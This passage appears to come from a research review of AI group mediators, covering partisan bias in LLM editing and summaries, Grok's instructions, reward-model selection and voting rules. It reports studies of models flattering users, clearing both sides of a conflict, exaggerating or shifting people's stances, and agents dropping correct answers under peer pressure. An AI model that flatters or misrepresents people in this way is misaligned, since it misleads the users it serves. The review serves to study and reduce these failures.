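A slight change of wording that affects every draft is much harder for a careful reader to spot than a position missing from the ballot. The most detailed evidence of such changes comes from Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*. They looked for directional bias, a consistent shift of texts toward one side of an issue, whatever side the original took.

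The researchers gave human-written texts to nine LLMs from the Llama, GPT, Gemma, Ministral and Qwen families. In one task, the model improved an existing Twitter post about abortion, atheism, climate change, feminism, Hillary Clinton or Donald Trump. In the other, it turned a one-sentence argument into a post, on topics that included gun control, the death penalty, nuclear energy and school uniforms. The tasks covered thirteen topics in total, with abortion appearing in both. The researchers instructed every model to keep "the user's voice and meaning". They worded each request in three ways and collected five answers to each wording.

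They scored every text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). The score was a weighted average from five classifiers, each built on a different embedding model, which measured whether the text was closer to the average human text in favour or to the average one against. The bias was the edited version's score minus the original's. For example, one post on feminism went from 0.70 to 0.97 after a Llama model rewrote a wry remark about wanting to improve the world as a proud declaration. They excluded edits that crossed the midpoint from the main analysis, reasoning that few people would publish a post that contradicted their own view. They then used a statistical model to estimate the average bias for each topic and LLM, accounting for the side the original took and for repeated use of the same text.

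Every model had directional biases, though a few model-topic combinations showed no clear shift. Gemma 3 12B, the model the paper examines most closely, shifted Twitter posts toward "in favour" on every topic except atheism. It did this for both Clinton and Trump, which doesn't look like simple party loyalty. Some of the shift may come from the cheerful tone models adopt when asked to make a post more engaging.

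The edits that crossed the midpoint show the direction more clearly. The table gives the percentage of texts on each side of the midpoint that editing moved to the other side, for Gemma 3 12B and GPT-5.6 Luna, the only proprietary model in the study.

| Topic | Gemma: for → against | Gemma: against → for | Luna: for → against | Luna: against → for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feminism | 0.4 | 60.8 | 0.9 | 18.8 |
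| Acknowledging climate change | 6.4 | 56.7 | 0.6 | 14.9 |
| Gun control | 0.2 | 31.6 | 0.6 | 20.8 |
| Abortion (Twitter posts) | 1.7 | 16.6 | 0.9 | 5.6 |
| Hillary Clinton | 0.7 | 11.7 | 0.5 | 2.3 |
| Donald Trump | 7.9 | 7.7 | 2.7 | 3.6 |
| Death penalty | 21.8 | 0.3 | 11.2 | 1.6 |
| Atheism | 19.3 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 3.6 |

All nine models changed more texts from opposing feminism and gun control to supporting them than the reverse, and more from supporting the death penalty to opposing it than the reverse. Luna did this less than Gemma on most topics, but it still turned about a fifth of the arguments against gun control into posts that scored as supporting it.

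Some of these reversals happen because the model misreads the original post. One Twitter user mocked alarm about cracking ice and added a hashtag calling climate change a hoax. A Ministral model missed the sarcasm and produced a post about new research on thinning Arctic ice. Such errors still matter for neutrality, because a model that misreads sarcasm mostly from one side will misrepresent that side more often.

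The classifiers are also fallible. They misjudged about 13% of the human Twitter posts and 18% of those on feminism, and Tsirtsis and colleagues say that human raters would be a valuable check. A mediator's task is also different because it reads opposing opinions together, and Carol's paragraph might restrain what the model does with Asha's. On the other hand, a group chooses from only a few statements, while a social network has millions of posts. Even on a social network, small biases could compound as people influenced one another in the same paper's simulation.

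### Why a model's stated opinions are a poor guide

Tsirtsis and colleagues tested whether a group could screen prospective mediators by asking about their political opinions. They asked each model to write a statement of its belief about each topic, scored the statements with the same classifiers, and compared the scores with the bias the model added when editing. Models tended to push texts towards the opinions they expressed, even when instructed to preserve meaning, but the correlation was 0.41, which accounts for only about 17% of the variation in bias.

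Atheism is the clearest exception. The models wrote favourably about atheism when asked directly, but when they edited other people's posts, they tended to shift them against it. One user had argued that because miracles are impossible, God is too. A Llama model turned this into a question about whether calling miracles impossible limits God's power. A plausible explanation is that a direct question about atheism prompts the models to write a reasoned defence of it, while a request to polish a post that mentions Jesus leads them to write in the uplifting style of religious posts online.

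The models' stated opinions suggested that they would favour the atheists in a mixed group, which was wrong about both the direction and the size of the bias. Training a model to answer questionnaires evenly would not necessarily change how it edits. To find out how a model will mediate, a tester has to give it people's opinions and examine what it writes.

### One guideline in Grok's instructions

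A leaning can also come from a sentence in the instructions a model is given. The social network X has a feature called "Explain this post", which uses the LLM Grok to add context to users' posts. X publishes the instructions it gives Grok, so Tsirtsis and colleagues could reproduce the feature and change its parts one at a time.

Researchers chose 39 pro-choice and 39 pro-life posts about abortion and had Grok 4.1 explain each one five times, using three bullet points each time. Another model, GPT-5.4, classified the resulting 1,170 claims. Of Grok's claims about pro-choice posts, 35% supported the post's stance and 10% opposed it. Most of its claims about pro-life posts supported the post's stance, and only 4% opposed it. After adjusting for repeated claims about the same post, the researchers estimated that Grok was 24 percentage points more likely to support a pro-life post's stance than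 a pro-choice one's, with a plausible range of 9 to 38 points.

X gave Grok four guidelines on what makes a good response. In one, X asked for "truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives if necessary", and told Grok to remain objective. ("Based" is internet slang for unapologetically holding one's views.) Adding this guideline to the other three raised the gap by about 20 points. Without it, the researchers found no statistically significant tilt in how often Grok echoed either side or in how often it contradicted either side.

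The guideline doesn't mention abortion, and it asks for objectivity. Its author may have had no view on the subject. A mediator's operator could make the same mistake with an instruction such as "avoid conventional compromises", and would learn of its effect only by running the mediator with and without it. The audit traces a bias to its cause, which studies of political leaning seldom do. But it covers one topic and posts from 2016, and the absence of a significant tilt in such a small sample doesn't prove that the other guidelines were neutral.

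### Pretraining, later training and instructions

Grok's tilt came largely from its instructions, which are the easiest source of bias to find and remove if the operator publishes them. Instructions can push a model in any direction. When Tsirtsis and colleagues told Gemma that it supported conservative views, its bias in favour of abortion weakened, and stronger wording reversed it.

Other leanings are in the model before anyone gives it instructions. During pretraining, when a model learns to predict the next word, it picks up whatever associations are common in its training text. Tsirtsis and colleagues found that models from different companies had largely similar biases, and they suggest overlapping internet data as a possible reason. On Habermolt, Low and colleagues noticed that agents hosted elsewhere by users wrote opinions that resembled one another just as closely as those of the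 platform's own agents, even though the outside agents presumably ran on a wider range of models. A group that seeks neutrality through diversity by collecting drafts from five companies' models may therefore get drafts that all share the same leaning.

Developers then train the model further, usually to be helpful, honest and harmless and to give answers that people rate highly. *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) argues that this training itself pushes models to the left. It acknowledges that much of the research on whether models lean left relies on multiple-choice questionnaires and yields unreliable findings, but concludes that the bias must exist because so many studies agree. That doesn't follow if the studies share a flawed method, because they could all be wrong in the same way.

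Tests of writing provide better evidence. *IssueBench* (2025), which used millions of realistic requests to measure slant in LLMs' writing assistance, found that every model it tested leaned towards the Democrats across 20 American issues. On ten of them, the models took more extreme positions than voters from either party. The paper couldn't determine the cause, but it cites a finding that models trained to be truthful also tended to lean left. If that is right, a developer may be unable to remove the lean without making the model less truthful, which users on both sides would object to.

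These studies don't cleanly separate the effects of pretraining from those of later training, which would require testing the same model before and after each stage. The distinction matters for the Habermas Machine because its drafting model was later trained on statements that British participants had rated highly. It may therefore have learned their taste in prose instead of the habits of a commercial chatbot. Tessler and colleagues found no statistical relationship between bias in the machine's statements and changes in participants' beliefs. They also note that one could build the same kind of mediator from off-the-shelf chatbots such as Gemini, ChatGPT or Claude. Such a mediator would inherit leanings from both stages of training and from its operator's instructions.

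### Slant in summaries of many people's views

Summarising a debate is closer to mediation than polishing one person's post is. The strongest recent study of it is *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (Cunningham, Cross and Greene, 2025). It used 1,242 speeches from 50 European Parliament debates in 2005 and 2006, given by 708 speakers from seven party groups. Five LLMs (Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5, Phi-4 and a small version of Gemma 3) summarised each debate using four methods, working from both an English translation and the original-language transcript. This produced 2,000 summaries.

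A summary can resemble a debate as a whole and still attribute a view to the wrong person or leave someone out. Cunningham and colleagues therefore had another LLM read each summary and reconstruct what each speaker had said, then compared the reconstruction with the actual speech. Three human experts checked a sample of these reconstructions and judged 96% of them accurate. The method distinguishes omission, where little of a speech can be recovered, from misrepresentation, where the reconstruction contains things the speaker never said.

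Speakers from left-of-centre parties fared better in the summaries by both Claude models. The same was true of Phi-4 once the researchers had used a method that stopped it from leaving out most of the speakers in the middle of a debate. Left-of-centre speakers fared better because the summaries included more of what they had said. The models did not noticeably distort what the other speakers had said. In a mediation, Ben might find nothing false in the group statement even though it included all of Asha's reasons and only one of his.

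The analysis adjusted for when people spoke, but not for how long or how clearly, so part of the gap could reflect differences between the speeches. The order of speaking also had a large effect, usually to the disadvantage of those who spoke in the middle. Telling the models to give everyone equal attention made no significant difference to this effect. Having the models summarise each speech separately, under headings such as position, argument and proposal, before combining the summaries removed much of it, but the partisan gap remained. A mediator could easily do the same with participants' paragraphs.

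Results for news summaries are more mixed. Huang, Maab and Yamagishi (2026), in *When Bigger Isn't Better*, had 13 open models summarise sets of articles, with each set covering one event from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. The models consistently gave centrist content too little space and partisan content too much, and medium-sized models were often fairer than the largest ones. In *A Multifaceted Analysis of Social Biases in Large Language Models* (2025), four LLMs wrote neutral summaries of 1,018 reports from centrist outlets. The better summaries were closer to left-leaning coverage of the same events, although DeepSeek's were fairly balanced. This similarity may be due to shared vocabulary as much as shared politics.

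The largest study found little slant. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (Xia, Batorski et al., 2026) examined 41,331 summaries of 13,777 American news articles by the AI features in Chrome, Edge and Perplexity's Comet browser. Of the articles with no ideological slant, 94.7% received summaries that also had no slant. Summaries toned down the slant of 28% of left-leaning articles and 33% of right-leaning ones, and they were about equally accurate for outlets of every leaning.

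The browsers did show one asymmetry, softening 41% of articles favourable to Republicans but only 23% of those hostile to them. For Democrats, the two figures were nearly equal. Xia and colleagues think this may reflect differences in how the articles expressed their stance. An LLM did the political labelling. The researchers validated it extensively, but a labeller that shared the summarisers' leanings could still mistake a slanted summary for a neutral one. Even so, the study is good evidence that a current model can condense a single text without adding an obvious partisan slant. It doesn't test what happens when twenty people disagree and the model has to decide whose point to include.

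### Losing the moderate view

A model can also misrepresent people without favouring the left or the right. Liu, Bien and colleagues (2026), in *Stance Drift*, had an LLM write an argument from a given position, such as "agree" or "disagree strongly", and then had the same model read the argument in a fresh session and identify the position. They tested nine LLMs on 112 debate propositions. By default, none of the models recovered the original position more than 70% of the time. GPT-5.4 recovered "agree strongly" in 99.6% of cases but plain "agree" in only 14.7%, mostly because it identified mild support as strong support. Asking it to check its work and giving it more computation for reasoning raised its overall rate from 59% to 78%.

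If something similar happens in a mediation, Dev is most at risk of being misrepresented. A draft that turns his conditional support into enthusiasm makes the group look more divided than it is. The experiment probably overstates the danger, since a model told only to "agree" has no reasons or conditions to preserve, whereas Dev's paragraph would supply both.

People's reactions support the same conclusion, though. For *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) asked British adults to write paragraphs on political questions and had Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT produce versions of their opinions. Readers who didn't know which paragraphs involved AI rated the AI-assisted writers 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident on a 100-point scale, and also less angry. The effects were smaller, but didn't disappear,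 when the model received a full paragraph instead of a few bullet points. They were larger for people whose own writing was weaker. Writers who had seemed unconfident gained about 18 points of apparent confidence, compared with fewer than three for those who had already seemed confident.

Models don't always exaggerate. In a randomised trial with 100 participants, *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) found that extensive use of an LLM produced a 70% change in the stance of essays, from for or against to neutral. The task may explain the difference, since a model asked to argue for a position tends to argue hard, while one asked to write a whole essay on a question may present both sides. A mediator's draft could misrepresent Dev by exaggerating, or misrepresent Carol by saying "We believe there are good arguments on both sides."

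Participants in Röttger and colleagues' study could edit the AI's text but did so only 23% of the time. They preferred the AI's version to their own paragraph in 63% of cases, often because they thought it expressed their opinion better. Most said they didn't want AI to make them look more extreme, but warning them that it tended to do so didn't change how often they edited or what they preferred. A group that votes on drafts and writes critiques may therefore miss distortions that its members would object to in principle.

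Telling the model to preserve the writer's stance didn't significantly reduce the exaggeration. Generating several versions, using reward models to predict how extreme each would seem to readers, and choosing the one closest to the writer's own text cut the exaggeration by 55%. It also reduced the share of cases in which writers preferred the AI's text to their own, from 59% to 49%. The Habermas Machine uses almost the same method, but it uses its reward model to select for approval instead of fidelity, and the two goals conflict.

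## How maximising predicted approval can flatter the group

The Habermas Machine selects the draft that it predicts the group will like best. This is a sensible way to find a statement people will accept if the predictions are good, but people also approve of statements that dodge the question, sound agreeable or leave out an awkward minority. Predicted approval therefore doesn't show whether a statement reflects real agreement. The problem is easiest to see in the 2022 predecessor, because Bakker and colleagues published its training objective in full.

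### The training objective

The ratings used to train the reward model came from groups of four or five people, each of whom wrote between 10 and 200 words on a question. They rated every statement twice, and the researchers discarded anyone whose two sets of ratings disagreed too much, which removed a third of the people who had contributed training data.

Write r(o, s) for the number that the reward model gives a statement s for a person with opinion o. The researchers trained the model on pairs of statements that the same person had rated more than one point apart, adjusting it until it tended to give the preferred statement the higher number. In the standard version of this method, the predicted probability that the person prefers statement a to statement b is:

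P(a over b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(o, a) − r(o, b)))

A lead of one point therefore amounts to a 73% forecast. Two rounds of data collection produced 10,434 such pairs.

When the finished system serves a group of n people, it writes sixteen drafts and picks the one with the highest average predicted score:

s* = arg max (1/n) Σ r(oᵢ, s), over the sixteen drafts

This formula includes neither truth nor representativeness, so each counts only to the extent that it raises people's ratings. Bakker and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't train the system for factual accuracy, though the statements they checked by hand were broadly accurate.

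The training also never compares one person's satisfaction with another's. If the model scored every statement two points higher for Ben than for Carol, training would not correct it, because each comparison uses one person's preference between two statements. This does no harm when the system picks the draft with the highest average score, since all sixteen drafts gain equally. Under a rule that protects the least satisfied person, the system could keep overlooking Ben.

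### What the 2022 system achieved

Participants preferred the system's statements to those of an LLM given only a prompt in more than 70% of comparisons. They also preferred them, by a smaller margin, to statements from the same trained model without the selection step, so choosing by predicted approval helped. Participants preferred the best-liked machine statement to the best-liked opinion from others in their group 65% of the time. That comparison was fairly easy for the system, because the people who wrote those opinions weren't looking for agreement.

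On about half the questions, the group was split over a blunt proposal such as "We should lower the speed limit on roads". The system produced a statement that everyone at least somewhat agreed with on fewer than half of these questions (40.8%, compared with 31.9% without the selection step).

In the exclusion experiment, the researchers silently left out one or two of the five opinions. The people whose opinions were left out agreed with the statement less than the others did, by 0.47 points on the seven-point scale (plausible range 0.21 to 0.73), but they rated the quality of its writing almost the same.

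So the system does tailor its statements to the group, but that isn't evidence against flattery, because flattery also requires tailoring. Whether a statement faithfully reflects five people's views or panders to them, it would appeal less to a sixth person whose opinion the model never saw.

### The resemblance to chatbot training

Companies train chatbots in much the same way. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which they prefer, and the developer trains the chatbot to score well. Bakker and colleagues say their method largely follows this earlier work. If people prefer answers that tell them they are right, the reward model learns to score those answers higher.

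There is some direct evidence that people prefer flattering replies. *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) examined collections of human preferences that developers use to train models. When users asked for advice, 38% of the preferred replies validated their feelings, against 33% of the rejected ones. Preferred replies were also more likely to hedge instead of giving clear guidance (58% against 54%). These gaps are small, but training a model to satisfy a small preference can have a large effect. *FIGS* (2026), a rival test, objects that ELEPHANT counts ordinary warmth as sycophancy when it scores single replies.

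Hong, Byun and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues*, compared models before and after this kind of training. They assigned each model a side in a debate, then had a user repeat "I do not agree with your argument" without giving reasons. When a small Llama model started out on its assigned side, it stayed there after the first objection 94% of the time before the training and 45% afterwards. A much larger Llama model hardly changed, going from 100% to 99%. But in a separate test with questions built on stereotypes, the larger models also gave in sooner after training.

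In one respect, the mediator's reward model makes flattery easier than a chatbot's does, because it receives the written opinion of the person whose approval it predicts. But the mediator optimises less strongly for that approval. It picks the highest-scoring of sixteen drafts, and the model that writes them was trained on quality ratings, not agreement ratings. This safeguard is only partial because, as Bakker and colleagues warn, participants may have rated a statement's quality partly by how much they agreed with it.

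### Telling both sides they are right

A chatbot usually gets only one side of a quarrel. Cheng and colleagues used this to test for what they call moral sycophancy, or affirming whichever side the user is on. They took 1,591 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong, choosing posts whose writers the forum had cleared. They had an LLM retell each story from the other party's point of view, then gave the two versions separately to eleven models and asked for a one-word verdict. On average, the models cleared both parties in 48% of the conflicts.

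It may be reasonable to clear both parties in some of these cases, since two people can fall out without either being much to blame, and the retold version may have made the second party more sympathetic. Still, even *FIGS* accepts that this paired test measures sycophancy more directly than ELEPHANT's other scores, because it doesn't penalise a kind tone.

In *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, Klem and Peters (2026) repeated the test in spring 2026 with newer models and 1,000 of the conflicts. They used each model through both its consumer app and the programming interface for developers. The table shows how often each model cleared both parties.

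| Model | Consumer app | Programming interface |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 21% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 38% | 22% |
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 45% | 20% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 43% | 82% |

Anyone building a mediator would probably use the programming interface, where three of the four models did fairly well. DeepSeek's result shows that a model may not behave the same way everywhere, so an operator can't learn how its mediator will behave by trying out the chatbot with the same name.

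The danger is greatest if a mediator talks to people one at a time. A chatbot that privately told Asha she was right, and then told Carol the same, would leave both less inclined to compromise. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found, in experiments with 2,405 people, that a single conversation with a sycophantic AI made people less willing to take responsibility and repair a conflict. Some designers try to prevent this through instructions. The tool in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) is instructed not to praise, validate or criticise a participant's stance, although this doesn't guarantee that the model obeys.

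### One statement for several audiences

The Habermas Machine has to give everyone the same text and has no private conversations, so it can't give Asha a statement that 16 is the right age and Carol one that it's 18. Any sentence that flatters one of them lowers the other's approval, so disagreement within the group acts as a check on flattery that a chatbot with a single user lacks.

The form of the input may also help, because the mediator reads a list of several people's opinions instead of a message from one person who says "I think". Hong and colleagues found that telling a model to reason as a third person named Andrew made it hold its position up to 63.8% longer in debates. Third-person framing helped less in Cheng and colleagues' test of moral sycophancy. When they rewrote the stories in the third person, GPT-4o's rate of clearing both parties fell only from 40% to 35%, and one Llama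 model's didn't fall at all.

*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) found that when a prompt contained a user's belief and a contrary claim from an apparently reliable source, models sided with the source more often than with the user. That is reassuring if the source is an election law and the user is wrong about it. But in a group of equals, the member who sounds most like a reliable source may just be the one who writes most confidently. Bakker and colleagues similarly worry that confident or authoritative users could gain influence over the statement.

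The same experiment shows why sycophancy is hard to remove. An intervention that reduced it also made the models less responsive to corrections from reliable sources. A mediator has to change its text when Ben points out an omission, so an intervention that made it less responsive to corrections in general would make it worse at mediating.

No published study appears to have measured sycophancy in an AI mediator that serves a whole group of people. The nearest measurements come from debates among AI agents. *Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (2025) found that sycophancy led groups of two and three agents to drop correct answers when they disagreed, a failure termed "disagreement collapse". Three agents debating without a judge were less prone to this than two. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) describes earlier work in which agents abandoned correct answers under peer pressure, even when stronger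 models outnumbered weaker ones. But these agents were flattering each other over questions with known answers, whereas a mediator can flatter a human group even if no member gives way to anyone.

### Ways to win approval without finding agreement

A mediator can't agree with everyone about the question itself, so it has to gain approval in other ways. Some are legitimate, such as saying that the five people want better political education if they all do. Others raise predicted approval without bringing anyone closer to agreement, and the evidence for these is uneven.

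#### Vagueness

"We believe the voting age should be fair" would probably appeal to all five people, because each can read their own answer into it. *Agora* (2026), which describes a tool for practising consensus-building, similarly says in its scoring guide that "the wage should be fair" may have high support but low quality. The tool's design assumes this, but *Agora* did not measure it. Tessler and colleagues expect the problem to grow with group size. They warn that maximising endorsement among thousands of people could produce "short, bland statements that say little of substance", while noting that the 2024 statements for groups of up to five were informative.

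Designers can counter this. The 2025 successor to *Generative Social Choice* told its LLM to take a single clear stance in great detail, and generally rejected statements below a minimum length to filter out meaningless ones. A mediator can't copy the instruction to take a single clear stance unchanged, because a group that disagrees doesn't have one.

Weak wording may state exactly what people agree on, so it doesn't prove that their agreement is false. *How to Agree Without Agreeing* (2026) describes what it would take to find out. Suppose a group passes 20 proposals. It records that somebody stood aside from 3 of them and that everybody actively supported 9, but it doesn't record who supported the other 8. The share of decisions with less than full support is then between 15% (3 of 20) and 55% (11 of 20). If the group recorded only that each proposal passed, the share could be anything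 from zero to 100%. A mediator that collects a rating from every member avoids this uncertainty if it publishes the ratings with the statement.

#### Pleasing tone

The 2022 system's statements received more "excellent quality" ratings than those of its rivals, and Bakker and colleagues admit they don't know exactly why people preferred them. Some of the extra agreement may have come from good writing. The exclusion experiment limits how much tone can explain, because people whose opinions the model hadn't seen liked the writing just as much but still agreed less. Cheng and colleagues found that people prefer validating replies, so a warm tone could plausibly win approval, but nobody has rewritten a mediator's statements in a colder style and asked a group to rate them again.

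#### Length

A longer statement has room for more people's points, but it can also just look more thorough. Bakker and colleagues tested whether their reward model had learned more than a preference for length by comparing it with a rule that always picks the longer statement. The reward model predicted people's choices better, so length can't be the whole explanation, but the model may still have overrated long statements. To find out, researchers would have to compare statements with the same content and different lengths. The 2024 comparison with human mediators raises the same question.

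#### Leaving out the point in dispute

A published example from the 2022 study shows how leaving out a point can raise a statement's predicted approval. Four people discussed whether Britain should ban smoking in the home. Three said no, and one said yes because of the burden on the health service. Two of the three opponents stressed protecting children, and one of those two said they would ban smoking around children. The full system wrote that smoking should be banned in public places but not in the home, and didn't mention children. The version without the selection step wrote that smoking "should be banned in the home if there are children present".

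The second statement looks like the better compromise, but people liked it less:

| Participant | Full system: no ban in the home | No selection step: ban if children are present |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (against a ban) | 5 | 4 |
| 2 (against a ban) | 7 | 6 |
| 3 (for a ban) | 3 | 2 |
| 4 (against, except around children) | 7 | 4 |

Everyone rated the full system's statement higher, including the person who disagreed with it, so any rule based on approval should choose it. Yet it omits participant 3's argument and any mention of children, the one subject on which the two sides might have agreed. Although one example can't show how often this happens, it shows that the most approved statement can differ from the most representative one, even when the ratings are real and there is no prediction error.

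#### Siding with the larger faction

The smoking statement also took the majority's side, which is the simplest way to raise average approval. In a more striking example, five people discussed whether the government should subsidise house prices. Three were in favour with conditions, one said it depended on the budget, and one was firmly against, arguing that subsidies discourage people from working and saving. The system's statement opened with the claim that "we" support subsidies. The rest was one supporter's paragraph, copied word for word, including the remark "I wouldn't want this to be seen as a handout to the idle". The statement left out the opponent's argument. Bakker and colleagues picked this example at random from the divisive questions.

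Their overall results are more favourable to the system. Its statements were rated higher than its rivals' statements, both on average and by the least satisfied member of the group. A system that gained approval only by abandoning dissenters wouldn't have raised the least satisfied member's rating. Tessler and colleagues also report that the 2024 system's first statements gave majority and minority views weight in proportion to their numbers. Under proportional weighting, a lone dissenter in a group of five still has only a fifth of the influence, and, as the house-price example shows, an average across many statements can hide individual ones that give the dissenter nothing.

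### People whose approval is hard to predict

All of this assumes that the forecasts are equally accurate for everyone. The reward model predicts a participant's rankings only from a paragraph written in five minutes. Suppose Dev writes "I ain't saying no to 16, just teach them first". A model trained on few sentences like this might misread the double negative as opposition and rank the drafts for him accordingly. Asha's polished writing doesn't carry this risk. They would still get one vote each in the simulated election, but Dev's would go to the wrong draft.

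Tessler and colleagues warn about non-standard English, but the research they cite concerns LLMs in general. Bakker and colleagues report only their reward model's overall accuracy, without separate figures for fluent writers and others, so the size of the gap in a working mediator is unknown.

The way the 2022 researchers collected their data could have widened the gap in how well the statements suited different people. They dropped people who rated the same statement inconsistently, which is a sensible precaution against careless clicking but could also have removed people who found the statements hard to read. The model also never received the opinion of anyone who hadn't finished writing when the five minutes ran out. The exclusion experiment suggests that these slow writers would receive a statement that suits them less well than it suits everyone else.

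A system that searches for the draft a minority likes best will overestimate that minority's approval, even if its forecasts are as likely to be too low as too high. Suppose sixteen drafts would each win 60% approval from a minority, and the forecasts miss by a random amount that is typically about 10 points. The draft with the highest forecast will then appear to have about 78% approval, because its forecast has the largest upward error. If the typical miss is 5 points, the figure is about 69%. The worse the system predicts a minority's approval, the larger the overestimate.

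### A worked example

Suppose a group has a majority and a minority, and is considering two statements, X and Y. 90% of the majority and 40% of the minority actually approve of X, while 70% of each approve of Y. The reward model predicts all of these rates correctly except the minority's approval of X, which it predicts to be 75%.

| Statement | Majority | Minority, true | Minority, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
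| X | 90% | 40% | 75% |
| Y | 70% | 70% | 70% |

A designer who wants to protect the minority might use a rule that scores each statement by the approval of its less satisfied side and picks the statement with the highest score. With the true figures, X scores 40% and Y scores 70%, so the rule picks Y. With the predicted figures, X scores 75% and Y scores 70%, so the rule works as intended but picks X, which most of the minority reject.

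Maximum equal approval doesn't help either. X has higher predicted approval than Y on both sides, so the rule eliminates Y as wasteful before comparing how balanced the two are.

The model has to be wrong by more than 30 points to cause this, because Y would still have won under the protective rule with any forecast below 70% for the minority's approval of X. A misread double negative or a vague paragraph can easily cause an error that large for one person, and one person is a large share of a minority of two or three.

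### What participants can correct

In the 2024 system, predictions select the four finalists, but people then rank them themselves, which stops the system from imposing a draft that the group actually dislikes. This protects against errors that affect everyone, but it does less for the minority in the example. Y may never have reached the final, because the simulated election had already preferred X. If both did reach it, the majority would probably rank X first and outvote the minority in the real election too.

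Critiques give the minority another chance, since its members can explain in their own words what is wrong with X. But the same reward model then scores the revised drafts. If it predicted Dev's views wrongly from his first paragraph because of how he writes, it may make the same mistake with his critique.

Tessler and colleagues also suggest showing participants the predictions so that they can correct them. A member of the minority who saw that the machine had counted them as a supporter of X could say otherwise, and a few such corrections would bring the forecast below 70% and put Y back in front. Checking sixteen forecasts for every question would be tedious, but a mediator could show only those for the leading drafts. It could also ask a clarifying question when it is unsure, such as whether Ellen would rather keep the age at 18 or record the disagreement. Such questions wouldn't catch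 a model that is confident and wrong. Tessler and colleagues present both ideas as tools to explore and don't report testing either.

Corrections would also give people a chance to cheat. In the voting-age group, Split beats both of its rivals if everyone is honest. Suppose Carol, who wants Keep to win, sees her predicted ranking and falsely says she likes Split least. Lower now beats Split, Split still beats Keep, and Keep still beats Lower, each by three to two. No draft beats both of the others, so Keep now has a chance of winning.

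## How the voting rule treats a minority

Even if every forecast were right and every ballot honest, a mediator would still need an aggregation rule to turn several rankings into one statement. The choice of rule matters most when a group has a larger and a smaller camp. Suppose five new people discuss the voting age, and the model writes five drafts:

- a: "The voting age should be 16 in every election."
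- b: "The voting age should be 16 once every school teaches politics."
- c: "We agree that schools should teach politics. We disagree about whether 16 is old enough to vote."
- d: "The voting age should stay at 18 for now, with a review in ten years."
- e: "The voting age should stay at 18 for good."

Three people rank the drafts a > b > c > d > e. The other two rank them in exactly the opposite order.

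### The average and the least satisfied member

The simplest rule picks the draft with the highest average approval. It counts everyone's satisfaction equally and lets one person's gain make up for another's loss. One way to measure approval is the Borda count, in which each person gives four points to their favourite draft, three to the next and so on down to zero. Draft a wins with 12 points, ahead of b with 11, c with 10, d with 9 and e with 8, even though two of the five people like it least. Ratings could produce a different winner because they show how strongly people feel.

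A second rule protects individuals the way the protective rule in the earlier example protected sides, by counting only the least satisfied member's approval. On the same points, a and e score 0, b and d score 1, and c scores 2, so c wins. Tessler and colleagues recount in their 2026 paper that Bakker's team tried a range of rules in 2022, from the plain average to one based only on the most dissenting participant.

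The rule that favors the least satisfied person protects a minority of any size. This is also the main objection to it, because one dissenter among a thousand people has as much power as two among five. Anyone can nearly dictate the result by giving every draft but one the lowest score.

### The Schulze method and near-duplicate drafts

The Schulze method, which the Habermas Machine uses, follows a different idea of fairness, that a draft should win if a majority prefers it to each of the others. In the example, draft a beats each of the others three to two, so it wins, just as it would if it beat them five to nothing.

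The Schulze method can produce a compromise. In the earlier group, Split won because Ellen's preferences fell between those of the two camps and decided both contests. A minority does badly when the majority is united.

When no draft beats all the others, the method compares chains of victories. A chain is only as strong as its narrowest win. Draft x wins if, for every rival y, the strongest chain from x to y is at least as strong as the strongest chain from y to x. In the cycle that Carol's false ranking created, every win is by a single vote, so every chain is equally strong and the three drafts tie, which gives Keep its chance of winning.

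A language model that writes sixteen drafts from the same five paragraphs will produce some that are nearly identical, and Tessler and colleagues chose this kind of rule so that these would not split the vote. Under a rule that counted only first choices, the three supporters of a lower age might each favour a different wording of a. Each wording would get one vote, and e would win with two.

The Schulze method prevents this because it satisfies independence of clones. *Independence of Approximate Clones* (Delemazure, 2026) defines two candidates as clones if every voter ranks them next to each other. A rule is independent of clones if removing one clone leaves the outcome unchanged, except that the remaining clone wins if the removed one would have won.

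Chooi and colleagues argue that a voting rule that is independent of clones can harm a minority. Such a rule treats drafts that voters see as interchangeable as a single draft. Suppose a model writes a neutral summary 99 times out of 100 and a statement insulting a minority the other time. If voters see the 99 neutral drafts as interchangeable, the rule reduces the choice to one neutral statement and one insult. The insult then wins if 51% of voters prefer it, even slightly.

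The example is as much an objection to majority rule as to clone protection. The insult beats each neutral draft 51 to 49, so it would win under any rule that always elects a draft that beats all the others, whether or not that rule is independent of clones. An average of ratings would reject the insult if the 51 barely preferred it and the 49 hated it. Clone protection does discard useful information, namely that the model almost never writes such a draft.

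The protection is also fragile, because it covers only exact clones. Two nearly identical drafts no longer count as clones if a single voter ranks another draft between them. Delemazure tested a weaker requirement, that at least one of two near-clones can be removed without changing the outcome, and proved that Schulze can fail even this with four or more candidates. The failures require unusual ballots, though. His results imply that when five people rank four finalists, as in the Habermas Machine's experiments, a failure can occur only if all four finalists are part of a cycle of victories. Across 2,581 sets of rankings from those experiments and votes from Scottish elections and figure skating, he found that the closer two candidates were to being clones, the less often removing one changed the winner.

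### The proportional veto core

Chooi and colleagues would judge drafts by the proportional veto core, a standard that the economist Hervé Moulin developed in the early 1980s. It is the set of options that no subgroup can block, where a subgroup's blocking power grows with its size. If 30% of the participants all prefer more than 70% of the drafts to some draft x, they can block x. A group of 60% can block x if they all prefer more than 40% of the drafts to it.

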